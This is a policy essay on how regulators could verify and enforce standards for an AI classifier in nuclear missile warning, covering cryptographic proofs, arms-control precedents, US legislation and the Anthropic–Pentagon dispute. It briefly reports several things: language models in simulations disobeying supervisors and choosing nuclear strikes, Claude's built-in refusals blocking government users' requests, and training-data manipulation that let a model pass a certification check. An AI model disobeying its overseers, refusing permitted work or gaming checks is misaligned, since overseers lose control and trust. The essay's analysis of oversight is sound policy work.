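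It may seem odd that anyone could check a long calculation without repeating it. Most of a neural network's work is multiplying tables of numbers. To check that table A times table B really equals table C, a checker can pick a random list of numbers r and test whether

A × (B × r) = C × r

For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, the full product takes a billion multiplications, while this check takes three million. If even one entry in C is wrong, the check will almost certainly catch it if r is random.

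In that example, the checker still sees the tables. In a zero-knowledge proof, the owner converts the model to whole numbers, runs it, and commits to the weights, input and intermediate values. Random challenges then test the committed numbers layer by layer, and the owner's answers reveal only whether the calculation is consistent. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main tool, sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a million-term sum to 20 short rounds of questions. For steps that are not simple arithmetic, the owner proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table. The checker also has to know that the weights are the right ones, so in *NanoZK* (2026) it compares the commitment with the model's announced identity.

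These proofs are slow to make but fairly quick to check. The closest published match to the launch classifier is ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.6 million weights. Chen, Tang and Kang (2025), in *ZKTorch*, took about an hour and three-quarters to prove its answer for one image, on a server with four terabytes of memory. Recent work on language models uses graphics processors and is often much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) times an existing system on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, add up timings for the separate parts to estimate how long it would take to prove a model's test score.

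| Source | Model | Weights | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-50, small images | 25.6 million | 1 hour 45 minutes | 63 seconds |
| Chen and colleagues | RetinaNet, larger images | 34 million | 14 hours 44 minutes | 20 minutes |
| *Towards Verifiable AI* | Llama 2 | 7 billion | 6.5 minutes | 2.4 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | Four language models | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds | Under half a second |
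| Liang and colleagues | Language model | 13 billion | 131 seconds | Under half a second |

The times in the table are only a rough guide because they depend heavily on the method, the hardware and the length of the input. Xia and colleagues, for example, measured 48 seconds for the system and model listed at 6.5 minutes. They also list a commercial prover, Attestable, that handles the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4 at 53 tokens (roughly, short words) a second on one graphics processor. At that speed, proving a 400-token intelligence summary would take about eight seconds.

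Some faster methods do not keep the model secret. Proofs from the lightweight method in *Towards Verifiable AI* take 12 milliseconds to check, but they include some of the model's weights and intermediate values, which rules the method out for a classified model.

Converting a model to whole numbers also changes its answers slightly. In tests by Chen and colleagues, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.46% to 76.04%, or about 42 more mistakes per 10,000 images. Even a change that small could matter for the launch classifier, which is allowed only one false alarm in 10,000 detections. So the regulator would have to test the whole-number version, and the crew would have to use the same version.

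### The warhead precedent

In 2014 the Princeton physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof, meant to let an inspector confirm that an object was a genuine warhead without learning how it was built.

The inspector first needs a reference warhead, perhaps from a randomly chosen missile on alert, where a fake is unlikely. A beam of neutrons then passes through the object to detectors on the far side. The number that gets through depends on the material in the way, so the raw counts would amount to a crude picture of the design. To hide it, the country that owns the warhead secretly loads each detector beforehand with the opposite pattern, so that a genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total. With invented numbers and a target of 1,000:

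| Detector | Count loaded beforehand | Genuine warhead adds | Total | Fake adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 550 | 450 | 1,000 | 400 | 950 |

The inspector sees only the totals. Neutron counts vary randomly, by about 32 either way at this level, so a total of 950 could be chance, but 1,200 could not. The counts loaded beforehand need the same random variation, or the scatter in the totals would reveal how many neutrons the warhead let through.

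A dishonest owner might load one set of detectors so that a fake passes. To prevent this, the owner prepares two sets, and the inspector decides at random which one goes with the reference and which with the object under inspection. This cheating would succeed half the time in one round, but only about once in 1,000 tries over ten rounds. The detectors are tubes of gel with tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, and they contain no electronics that could store or leak data.

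The 2014 paper relied on computer simulations. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico built the system and tested it on two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium. The system could tell the correct arrangement of cubes from altered ones without revealing the correct arrangement. They did not test it on a real warhead, and no arms treaty has adopted the method.

The device compares two objects, which is enough for a warhead treaty because the inspector doesn't have to judge whether the warhead is well designed. Checking whether two software files are the same is trivial, but a regulator also has to judge whether the approved file is good enough, which no comparison can determine.

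Physical measurements also depend less on the owner's honesty. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked alike from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. A report about software comes from a computer that the inspected party owns. Software is also much easier to copy. An operator can copy a model in seconds and run it in another building, while a warhead in the inspection hall cannot be on a missile at the same time.

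### What the launch classifier's operator could prove

The regulator could start by publishing commitments to the approved classifier. The crew's machine would then produce an attestation report every hour. A small device that the inspectors seal and leave on site could supply the random numbers, so the warning network would not need an outside connection. At the end of the year, the regulator might announce that the approved version ran for 8,752 of 8,760 hours, which would allow a senator to ask about the other eight hours.

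Zero-knowledge proofs would be most useful after an incident. Suppose a false alarm reached the president, and Congress suspected that someone had altered the logs to blame the software. The operator could prove that the approved model outputs 0.97 for the recorded measurements, without disclosing the measurements or the weights. If proving the classifier's output took as much computation as proving ResNet-50's, the proof would take longer than a missile's flight, so it could not help the crew at the time. Proving all 100 detections a day would then occupy about eight servers. The classifier would probably need less computation than that, because it reads a short series of measurements rather than a whole image.

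The operator could also prove test results this way, but only if the developer does not know the test data in advance. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) used such knowledge to manipulate a model's training data. The model passed a cryptographic check with over 99% accuracy, then scored below 30% on new data of the same kind. The cryptography worked correctly, but it proved only the score on the known test. Six of the nine published certification schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable.

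Liang and colleagues avoid this by making the developer commit to the model before the auditor picks the test. For the classifier, cleared inspectors would have to pick the detections, since outsiders cannot see them. If each result took as long to prove as one from ResNet-50, proving all 30,000 test results would take six years on one server, or about a week on 300. Outsiders would then know that the approved model had passed the inspectors' test, but they would still have to trust that the inspectors had chosen a fair test.

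| Claim | Technical evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The approved version is running | Fingerprint and attestation | Whether someone tampered with the hardware |
| It gave this detection a score of 0.97 | Zero-knowledge proof | Whether the measurements came from the satellite |
| It passed the regulator's test | Zero-knowledge proof, with the test chosen afterwards | Whether the test resembles real use |
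| It is safe | None | Everything the safety case has to argue |
| Crews question its labels | None | What people do in the room |
| No undeclared model is in use | None | What runs on every other machine |

A dangerous model would pass attestation if the regulator had approved it. The proofs also would not reveal that an officer accepts every label in four seconds. If the operator put an unapproved classifier on a laptop beside the official screen and the crew came to prefer it, every hourly report would still be correct, and only an inspector with access to the room could find the laptop.

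### What nuclear-armed states have promised

The same problem is much worse between rival countries, because their inspectors cannot enter each other's warning centres. For now, these countries have only public promises to rely on. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, as having endorsed human control in some form. The wording varies, and some of the promises would not cover a launch classifier.

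| State | Promise | Would it cover a launch classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| United States (2026) | A human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Yes |
| Britain and France (2022) | Human control of actions "critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Yes |
| Russia (2026) | Human judgment plays a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons | Perhaps |
| China (2025) | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Probably not, since a warning satellite is not a weapon |
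| India (2026) | Decisions on nuclear weapons stay under human control | Unclear |
| Pakistan | Supports human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | Probably not |

The American promise is a policy, not a law. The word "informing" in that promise matters more as the use of AI spreads. In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were now integral to the command's mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

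The United States and China first made a joint statement on the subject in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement covers the final decision but not the warnings or summaries that lead up to it.

In September 2026, Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey, both Democrats, urged President Trump to get a commitment from Xi himself that humans would control nuclear launches. The Hitavada quotes their letter in *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026). Trump and Xi met later that month and agreed to set up an AI safety channel, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

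Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told CNBC that both leaders agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). His remarks go further than the 2024 statement in one respect, because they also cover conventional war. But he did not define "major" or "involved", or mention nuclear warning.

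Bessent was speaking in an interview, and a spoken summary is easier to dispute later than a written text. Xi called for cooperation on AI safety during the summit, a much broader aim than human control of weapons (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

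The two leaders also signed a declaration with President Putin in Shenzhen. It repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date for it and made no arms-control commitments, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.

### Why a rival cannot check the promises

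Suppose American inspectors visited a Chinese warning centre and watched an officer approve an alert. They would not know whether he was free to refuse it, whether he had any information apart from the AI's, or whether the software would have gone ahead without him. China could also change the settings as soon as the inspectors left. Removing the need for human approval may take only a software update, whereas restoring a banned missile would take factories and months of work, which satellites might notice.

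Cryptographic methods do not help much here. An attestation report depends on trust in the chip's manufacturer, and China would have little reason to believe a report that an American company vouched for. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid that problem because they rely on mathematics, but they would show only that a certain secret program had run. The rival would never have tested that program and could not tell what else was running.

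Watching for large amounts of computing power would not help either, because a launch classifier could run on one computer. Researchers often suggest this method for agreements on the most advanced AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) deals with rules on large-scale development and use, which take whole data centres.

Even an honest government might not be able to vouch for its own system. Fujimoto and Benz write that no method exists for verifying whether an advanced model's decisions will lead to catastrophic escalation. They cite simulations in which language models disobeyed their supervisors' orders and chose nuclear strikes.

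### Whether partial measures are worth having

Sceptics conclude that limits nobody can verify are useless or even harmful, since an honest country would restrain itself while a dishonest one gained an advantage. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons supports their view. It has no verification system, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Fujimoto and Benz think military AI would be even harder to verify, because software is intangible, changes quickly and has many civilian uses.

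But countries have less incentive to cheat on human control over launches. A secret stock of anthrax gives its owner a weapon, whereas a country that secretly removes its duty officers gains a few minutes and becomes more likely to start a nuclear war by mistake. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov judged the report a false alarm, which benefited the Soviet Union as much as the United States. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds.

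The sceptics' case is stronger for planning and decision support, where faster software could give a military advantage. A pledge to go slowly there would be tempting to break and almost impossible to check.

Fujimoto and Benz suggest governments begin with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting limits. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) similarly calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. Four confidence-building measures seem feasible for warning systems.

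Governments could start by agreeing on definitions. None exist yet, and Russia opposes using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define them. A narrower definition might avoid that objection. For example, a human could count as controlling a warning system only if they can see data that the AI has not processed and have the authority to reject the AI's label. Writing down this definition would not reveal any secrets.

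Countries could also exchange safety practices. In 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, publicly described the electronic locks that the United States was fitting to its nuclear weapons, at least partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt similar locks. Today the United States could tell China that it never uses the same model for both a warning and its confirmation, and tests crews with planted errors. A Chinese false alarm could kill millions of Americans, so the United States would benefit from helping China improve its warning system, though some Americans would object. The more serious worry is that the details could help an attacker. If China knew exactly how long American crews wait for radar confirmation, it would know when jamming the radar would do the most harm.

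Countries could go further by holding demonstrations for each other. At the end of 1999, when many people feared that the date change would make computers fail, Russian and American officers monitored missile-warning data together in Colorado. The two countries agreed in 2000 to open a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened. A modern version might let visitors watch a crew use an unclassified stand-in for the launch classifier and reject a false label. The host could pick its best crew and work differently the next day, so the demonstration would show what the country can do but not whether it normally does it.

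Notifying rivals of incidents is probably the best place to begin, because a rival can check part of it. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war. If American bombers start their engines after a false alarm, China may well see them and will know whether an explanation arrived. But such a promise is easy to neglect. The agreement was already in force in 1979, when Brezhnev complained to Carter about NORAD's false alarm.

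The AI channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September could carry such messages without a new treaty. This matters because Trump rejected global regulation of AI during the November summit, as Euronews reported. The two governments would have to decide in advance what counts as an incident. A sensible list would include any false warning that reached senior officials or caused forces to move. Each side could then report that a learned model was involved without saying which model or how it failed.

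## Enforcing the standard

If inspectors find that the launch classifier fails its standard, or an hourly attestation report shows that it is running an unapproved version, the crew will keep seeing the classifier's labels until someone with the authority to remove it does so. In the United States, that authority is divided among Congress, the Pentagon's leaders, contracting officers and, occasionally, the courts. Most of the people who hold it either work for the department that wants the system or know only what the department tells them.

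### Approval before use

Refusing approval is the easiest way to stop a bad system, because the crew does not yet depend on it. It also suits secret programmes better than any later measure, because a programme office must show its evidence to get approval, whereas after deployment the regulator has to find the problem itself.

Gillibrand's bill, S. 4656, contains the most detailed American procedure of this kind, although it was not law in December 2026. The defense secretary would first have to designate missile warning as a high-consequence use. If he did, the U.S. Senate text would set these deadlines:

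| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Written approval | An Under Secretary of Defense, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, or someone more senior | Before operational use |
| Notice of deployment to the armed services committees | Defense secretary | 15 days before, or up to 48 hours after in extraordinary circumstances |
| Report of stolen weights, foreign infiltration, a compromised supply chain or poisoned data | Contractor | 72 hours after discovery |
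| Report of a serious vulnerability or worrying model behaviour | Contractor | 7 days after discovery |
| Notice of the incident to the committees | Defense secretary | 7 days after the report or the department's own discovery |

The official who approves the system belongs to the department that the bill is meant to regulate. One of the Under Secretaries runs the Pentagon's purchasing, so he could approve a classifier that his own office bought. A signature at this level still has some value, because an Under Secretary who signs for a system that later fails may have to explain himself to the Senate. But that happens only after the failure, and only if the Senate hears about it. Congress could fix most of these problems by also requiring the regulator's written agreement.

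The notice to Congress would summarize the tests, list the system's known limits and name the people accountable for it. The committees could not veto the system. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can block an executive action only by passing a law, which it would be very unlikely to do in 15 days if the president objected. The notice would be useful mainly because a committee chair could respond by calling the secretary, delaying a nomination or threatening next year's budget. In extraordinary circumstances, the crew might already be using the system when the notice arrived. The secretary would decide which circumstances were extraordinary but would have to explain why.

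The same bill is much stricter about some autonomous weapons. If a weapon fell outside the bill's exceptions, the Pentagon could field it only after Congress passed a resolution naming it, and the authorisation would expire after three years. The expiry date would be worth copying for missile warning, but the vote probably would not be, because most members of Congress could know little about a secret classifier except its name.

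A programme office could avoid the bill's notice requirement in two ways. The bill requires notice only for the first deployment of a "category" of application, so once one launch classifier has been deployed, a different company's model might not need notice. It also exempts testing and experiments in a controlled environment, so an office could call the classifier a trial for three years while the crew looked at its labels every night. A regulator should treat a system as deployed once anyone on duty can see its output.

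### Waivers

The bill has no formal waiver for its approval requirements, only the loose phrase "as appropriate to the application". A waiver would be better because somebody would have to sign it.

Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, three senior officials normally approve a weapon before development, and three approve it again before use. Any of them can ask the deputy secretary to waive the reviews for an urgent military need. Basumallik and colleagues describe how Congress has gradually demanded more information. The 2024 defence act required a briefing on any change to the directive, and the 2025 act required annual reports until the end of 2029 that include weapons with waivers. Section 1061 of the 2026 act added the unclassified notice within 30 days of each waiver.

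The Pentagon can extend a waiver without sending a second notice, so a six-month waiver could last six years. Basumallik and colleagues propose requiring an update for each extension, and regular updates on waivers with no end date.

These rules may also change. In June 2026 President Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to submit a new version of the directive, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policy, told the outlet that he saw more continuity than change. The Senate committee's draft of the 2027 act would put much of the directive into law without directly addressing waivers, so it is unclear whether waivers would still be allowed. The launch classifier is not a weapon, so the Pentagon could exempt it from its internal rules without sending Congress a section 1061 notice.

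For nuclear warning systems, a sensible law would let only the defense secretary grant a waiver, for one version of one system and for no more than 60 days. The regulator and the committees would be told within 48 hours, and an extension would need the president's signature. On the last day, it would be safer for the software to show the crew a warning and automatically message the regulator than to switch itself off, because that day might fall in the middle of a crisis.

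### Funding conditions

Congress can forbid spending on an unapproved classifier or withhold money until the Pentagon meets a condition. Secrecy is less of an obstacle here than elsewhere because the defence committees already set the budgets of secret programmes in classified annexes. The Congressional Research Service cites a recent example, section 1509 of the 2026 act, which limits funds for a project to connect the armed forces' command systems until the secretary provides a framework for guiding investment and measuring progress.

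A poor document can easily meet a condition like that, so Congress should release money for the classifier only when the regulator certifies the system. The Pentagon might get around this by paying for an update from another account, perhaps as routine satellite maintenance. In 2019 it moved billions of dollars to a border wall that Congress had declined to fund in full.

Cutting off funding can also make warning systems less safe by stopping repairs. Congress could instead withhold money for new features or for something officials would personally miss. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that the Senate's version of the 2027 act restricts some officials' travel until they meet specified objectives. Such a restriction affects the people responsible without disrupting the warning crew's work.

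### Contract clauses

A regulator usually has no direct authority over a software company, so the government has to set its requirements by contract. The contracting officer, who works for the buyer, can require training records, a count of failed test attempts and permission before every update, and can withhold payment if the company refuses. If the company falsely certifies that it complied, the False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its loss.

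These clauses can be secret, but a court may be unable to enforce them. In 1991 the Navy cancelled the A-12 stealth aircraft. The contractors argued that the government had withheld knowledge they needed about stealth technology, and the government replied that a court could not examine that claim without exposing secrets. In 2011 the Supreme Court let neither side collect the more than $1 billion it wanted from the other. A dispute over faulty training data for the launch classifier could end the same way. Congress should therefore require the Pentagon to hold back the final payment until the regulator certifies the model.

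A contracting officer under pressure to deliver may choose not to enforce a clause. Another common gap is that a clause binds the main contractor but not the smaller company that cleans the data.

### The dispute over Anthropic's contract limits

In 2026 Anthropic tested whether an AI supplier could limit the military's use of its models by contract. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, among other uses. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its limits but kept those two prohibitions.

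On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to exclude it from defence work as a supply-chain risk, or to compel its services under a law covering products essential to national security. Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how to fight a war, within the law, and that no company should have a veto. It also said existing rules prohibited the uses that worried Anthropic. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception. This is a strong objection in the case of missile warning, because nobody could wait for a company's approval during an alert.

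Anthropic argued that its models were not reliable enough to be used to kill without human supervision, and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. It said it had never objected to a particular military operation, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A regulator should want companies to give such warnings, because a company may know better than its customer where its model fails.

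Two courts have reached different conclusions, partly because they applied different statutes. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She also found that Hegseth's designation broke the procurement law he had cited, but she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

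On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under a separate 2018 supply-chain law. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. The majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

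On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court reverses this ruling too, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

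Whoever wins, the supplier never had much power to enforce its limits. Judge Lin found that the limits were purely contractual and that Anthropic could not see how the military used the model. Without that visibility, a company can enforce a limit only by training the model to refuse certain tasks. The appeals court noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In one known case, a health agency was using the ordinary commercial version. A refusal could be disastrous in a warning centre, so a regulator should test for refusals as it would for any other fault.

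The two limits would not have covered the launch classifier, because it neither kills anyone nor watches Americans. The Pentagon also had other suppliers, which Hegseth told Anthropic had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal soon after the talks collapsed. If a limit matters for safety, Congress needs to write it into law so that it binds every supplier.

### Orders to stop using a system

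The removal of Claude is also the best public evidence of how long a stop order takes. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that on 6 March Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from systems including those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. Only Davies could grant an exemption, and only for critical work with no viable alternative. The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that she told officials to prioritise critical systems such as nuclear ones. Her instruction does not prove that Claude was in any of these systems.

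Hegseth's six-month deadline would have ended on 27 August, but Davies's first memo moved it to 2 September. Breaking Defense (2026) obtained a second memo that moved it to 29 September and no longer described Anthropic as an unacceptable risk. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that by 11 September officials expected to have all classified work off Anthropic's models by October. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Pentagon stopped using Claude more than a month after Hegseth's deadline. A Korean report, 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), relays the BBC's explanation that Claude was built into several systems. Judge Lin had also blocked part of the ban in the spring, which may have slowed the removal.

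The National Nuclear Security Administration acted much faster. Three days after Trump's order, it told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models. Pausing a research project is presumably easier than replacing software that analysts use every day in a war.

A regulator would have to address a stop order to the operator, because the supplier may be unable to carry it out. Once the military has installed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot access, change or shut it down. Outsiders could not confirm that the operator had complied with a secret order, so inspectors would need to check the machines. The inspectors would also have to look inside other companies' products, where a contractor may not know exactly who supplied which code.

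Exemptions are the easiest way to evade such an order. An operator who never builds an alternative can truthfully claim that no viable alternative exists. The regulator should therefore require a working replacement before it approves a system. For the launch classifier, that replacement would be the old threshold software.

### Incident reports

Under S. 4656, the contractor's period for reporting an incident begins when the contractor discovers it. A company that cannot see its customer's prompts would probably never discover that its model had left a missile sighting out of an intelligence summary, so the reporting period would never begin.

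The launch classifier's maker might not have to report anything, because the duty applies only to companies that supply "frontier" models, which the secretary designates from among general-purpose and other large-scale models. A small classifier that only recognises rocket flames is unlikely to qualify. The secretary's own duty to notify Congress looks wider, because it includes incidents that the department discovers in any AI model. But worrying behaviour counts only if nobody has already disclosed it to the department, and a lawyer could argue that the safety case disclosed the known rate of false alarms.

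The bill would send reports to the department's purchasing, technology and cyber offices. It leaves out Strategic Command and the testing office, although the secretary could add them. Congress might not learn of a dangerous fault for 14 days, because the contractor and then the secretary would each have seven days to report it. That delay is tolerable for Congress, but the next crew on shift would need the warning much sooner. Crews should report a serious error to their commander immediately and to the regulator within a day.

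The Senate committee's draft would instead create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. The near misses matter most for warning systems. If the classifier labels sunlight as a launch and radar corrects it, no harm results, and the bill might not require a report. Five such cases in one winter would show a pattern that someone reading separate notices could miss. NORAD kept no such record before 1980.

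The two schemes would work best together, with the repository used to find patterns and the deadlines used to get urgent cases reported quickly. Both depend on someone deciding that an event is worth recording. For example, a warning centre could report a false alarm without mentioning the AI's role. To catch such omissions, the regulator would compare the reports with the classifier's automatic logs, which record every alarm however the crew describes it.

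### Audits and penalties

Inspectors general and GAO can see a great deal of secret material, but departments don't have to follow their recommendations. Their audits would be most useful for checking whether the other means of enforcement are working. An auditor could compare the end date on each waiver with the date the crew stopped using the system, or the approved versions with those in service. Departments commonly respond to a critical audit by agreeing with it and doing very little. Congress could make that harder by having the classifier's approval lapse at its next renewal if a serious finding is still unresolved.

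Gillibrand's bill sets no penalties, so an official who missed every deadline would risk only criticism at a congressional hearing. Penalties in the nuclear forces can be severe when mistakes become known. In August 2007, airmen in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Nobody noticed for about 36 hours. The public learned of it because officers told Military Times. Investigators later examined a second mistake, in which the military had shipped fuses for nuclear missiles to Taiwan. After that investigation, Defense Secretary Robert Gates forced out the civilian head of the Air Force and its top general in June 2008.

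Punishing everyone who makes a mistake would encourage crews to hide errors. Since the 1970s, pilots in the United States who promptly report an accidental violation to a confidential system run by NASA have usually avoided a penalty. A nuclear regulator could similarly protect an officer who reports accepting a wrong label, and reserve punishment for people who delete logs or knowingly use an unapproved version.

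Contractors are harder to punish because only one company may be able to maintain the classifier. If the government bars that company from new work, the warning centre may suffer as much as the company. Withholding part of its fee is less disruptive. Giving a second company access to the data would make a ban more credible.

Any power to exclude a supplier also needs safeguards. Judge Lin found that the government's entire rationale for excluding Anthropic was in a four-page memo, and that nothing in the record discussed milder measures. The appeals court found that the evidence was sufficient and the notice was fair, at least under the other statute. A regulator could avoid much of this dispute by setting out its evidence in writing and hearing the company before it acts, except in an emergency.

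### Whistleblowers

An officer or engineer who works with the classifier may know about a fault long before an inspector does. A member of the armed forces may report it to an inspector general or a member of Congress, and federal law forbids reprisals. A contractor's engineer has similar protection when reporting a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety. Separate rules cover intelligence contractors. These laws don't protect someone who gives secrets to a journalist.

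Secrecy limits whom a whistleblower can tell. If the fault involves a special access programme, the whistleblower can only report it to someone on the programme's access list, which the programme office controls. The best solution is to name the regulator in law as an authorised recipient of such reports, since some of its inspectors should already be on the list.

Intelligence agencies have their own procedure for "urgent concerns". An inspector general has 14 days to decide whether a complaint is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to Congress. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president, on the advice of the Justice Department. Congress received it weeks late, and only because the inspector general had told the committees that it existed.

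The most effective reprisal against a whistleblower is to suspend their security clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal workers' appeals could not review the reasons for denying a clearance. Under later rules, a panel of inspectors general can examine a suspected reprisal but can only recommend a remedy. Gillibrand's bill adds no protection. Congress could require an outside decision within 30 days whenever an agency suspends the clearance of someone who has complained about nuclear AI. Some complaints will be mistaken or malicious, and an agency still needs to remove a real security risk at once. The person could therefore lose access but keep their pay until the decision.

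### What courts can do

Ordinary people can hardly ever sue over nuclear warning systems. In the 1980s Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, argued that computerised plans to launch on warning unlawfully took the decision away from elected leaders. The courts dismissed the case without examining how the computers worked. The regulator could not easily sue either, since judges rarely hear disputes between two parts of the executive branch.

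A lawsuit that got further could still fail because of the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence if disclosing it would endanger national security. The Supreme Court established the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). A B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment had crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilian engineers asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, and the Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. The report became public about half a century later, and it described an engine fire and missing heat shields but revealed almost nothing about the secret equipment.

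The state secrets privilege is sometimes justified, because a trial over the launch classifier could reveal the faintest flame that a satellite can detect. But a contractor or an injured officer might also lose a good case because the evidence is withheld. Congress could let a judge read the logs in private with a cleared expert, much as the court that oversees foreign surveillance already reviews secret material.

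Anthropic got a hearing because it knew that the government had harmed it and could prove much of its case from emails and public statements. Even so, in April the appeals court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The court was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". A nuclear crisis would make judges even more reluctant, so the regulator should not depend on a court order to have a dangerous system switched off.

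### Whether to suspend the launch classifier

Suppose one of the five satellites that feed the launch classifier wears out, and the contractor retrains the classifier to read data from the replacement's new sensor. The defense secretary waives the usual tests, because otherwise the old threshold software would have to cover that satellite's region. In the next 60 days, the updated classifier raises five false alarms, all from the new satellite, and radar rules out each one. A classifier at the approved limit of one false alarm per 10,000 detections would average about 0.6 in the 6,000 detections made over that period, and would have roughly a one in 2,500 chance of raising five or more. The regulator can therefore be fairly sure that the update made the classifier worse.

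The operator objects that suspension would weaken missile warning, because the updated classifier recognised all 40 launches in its trials, whereas the old software misses about 5 in 100. But 40 successes only show that the update's miss rate is probably below about 7 in 100, so it may be better or worse than the old software at detecting missiles.

The regulator has three main choices. The figures below are invented and based on the assumption that an independent radar system fails to rule out one in every 1,000 false alarms.

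| Choice | False alarms a year | Launches missed | False alarms that get past radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the update on all five satellites | 30 | Unknown, perhaps up to 7 in 100 | One every 33 years |
| Use the old software on all five | 12 | 5 in 100 | One every 83 years |
| Use the last approved version on four and the old software on the new one | 5 | 1 in 100 on four, 5 in 100 on the new one | One every 190 years |

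The regulator should choose the third option. Suspending the whole classifier would disable the working version along with the faulty one. Warning would still be somewhat weaker under the new satellite than with a sound classifier, mainly against a single missile or a very small attack. Software that missed five missiles in an attack of 100 would still report the rest, unless it could not detect that type of missile.

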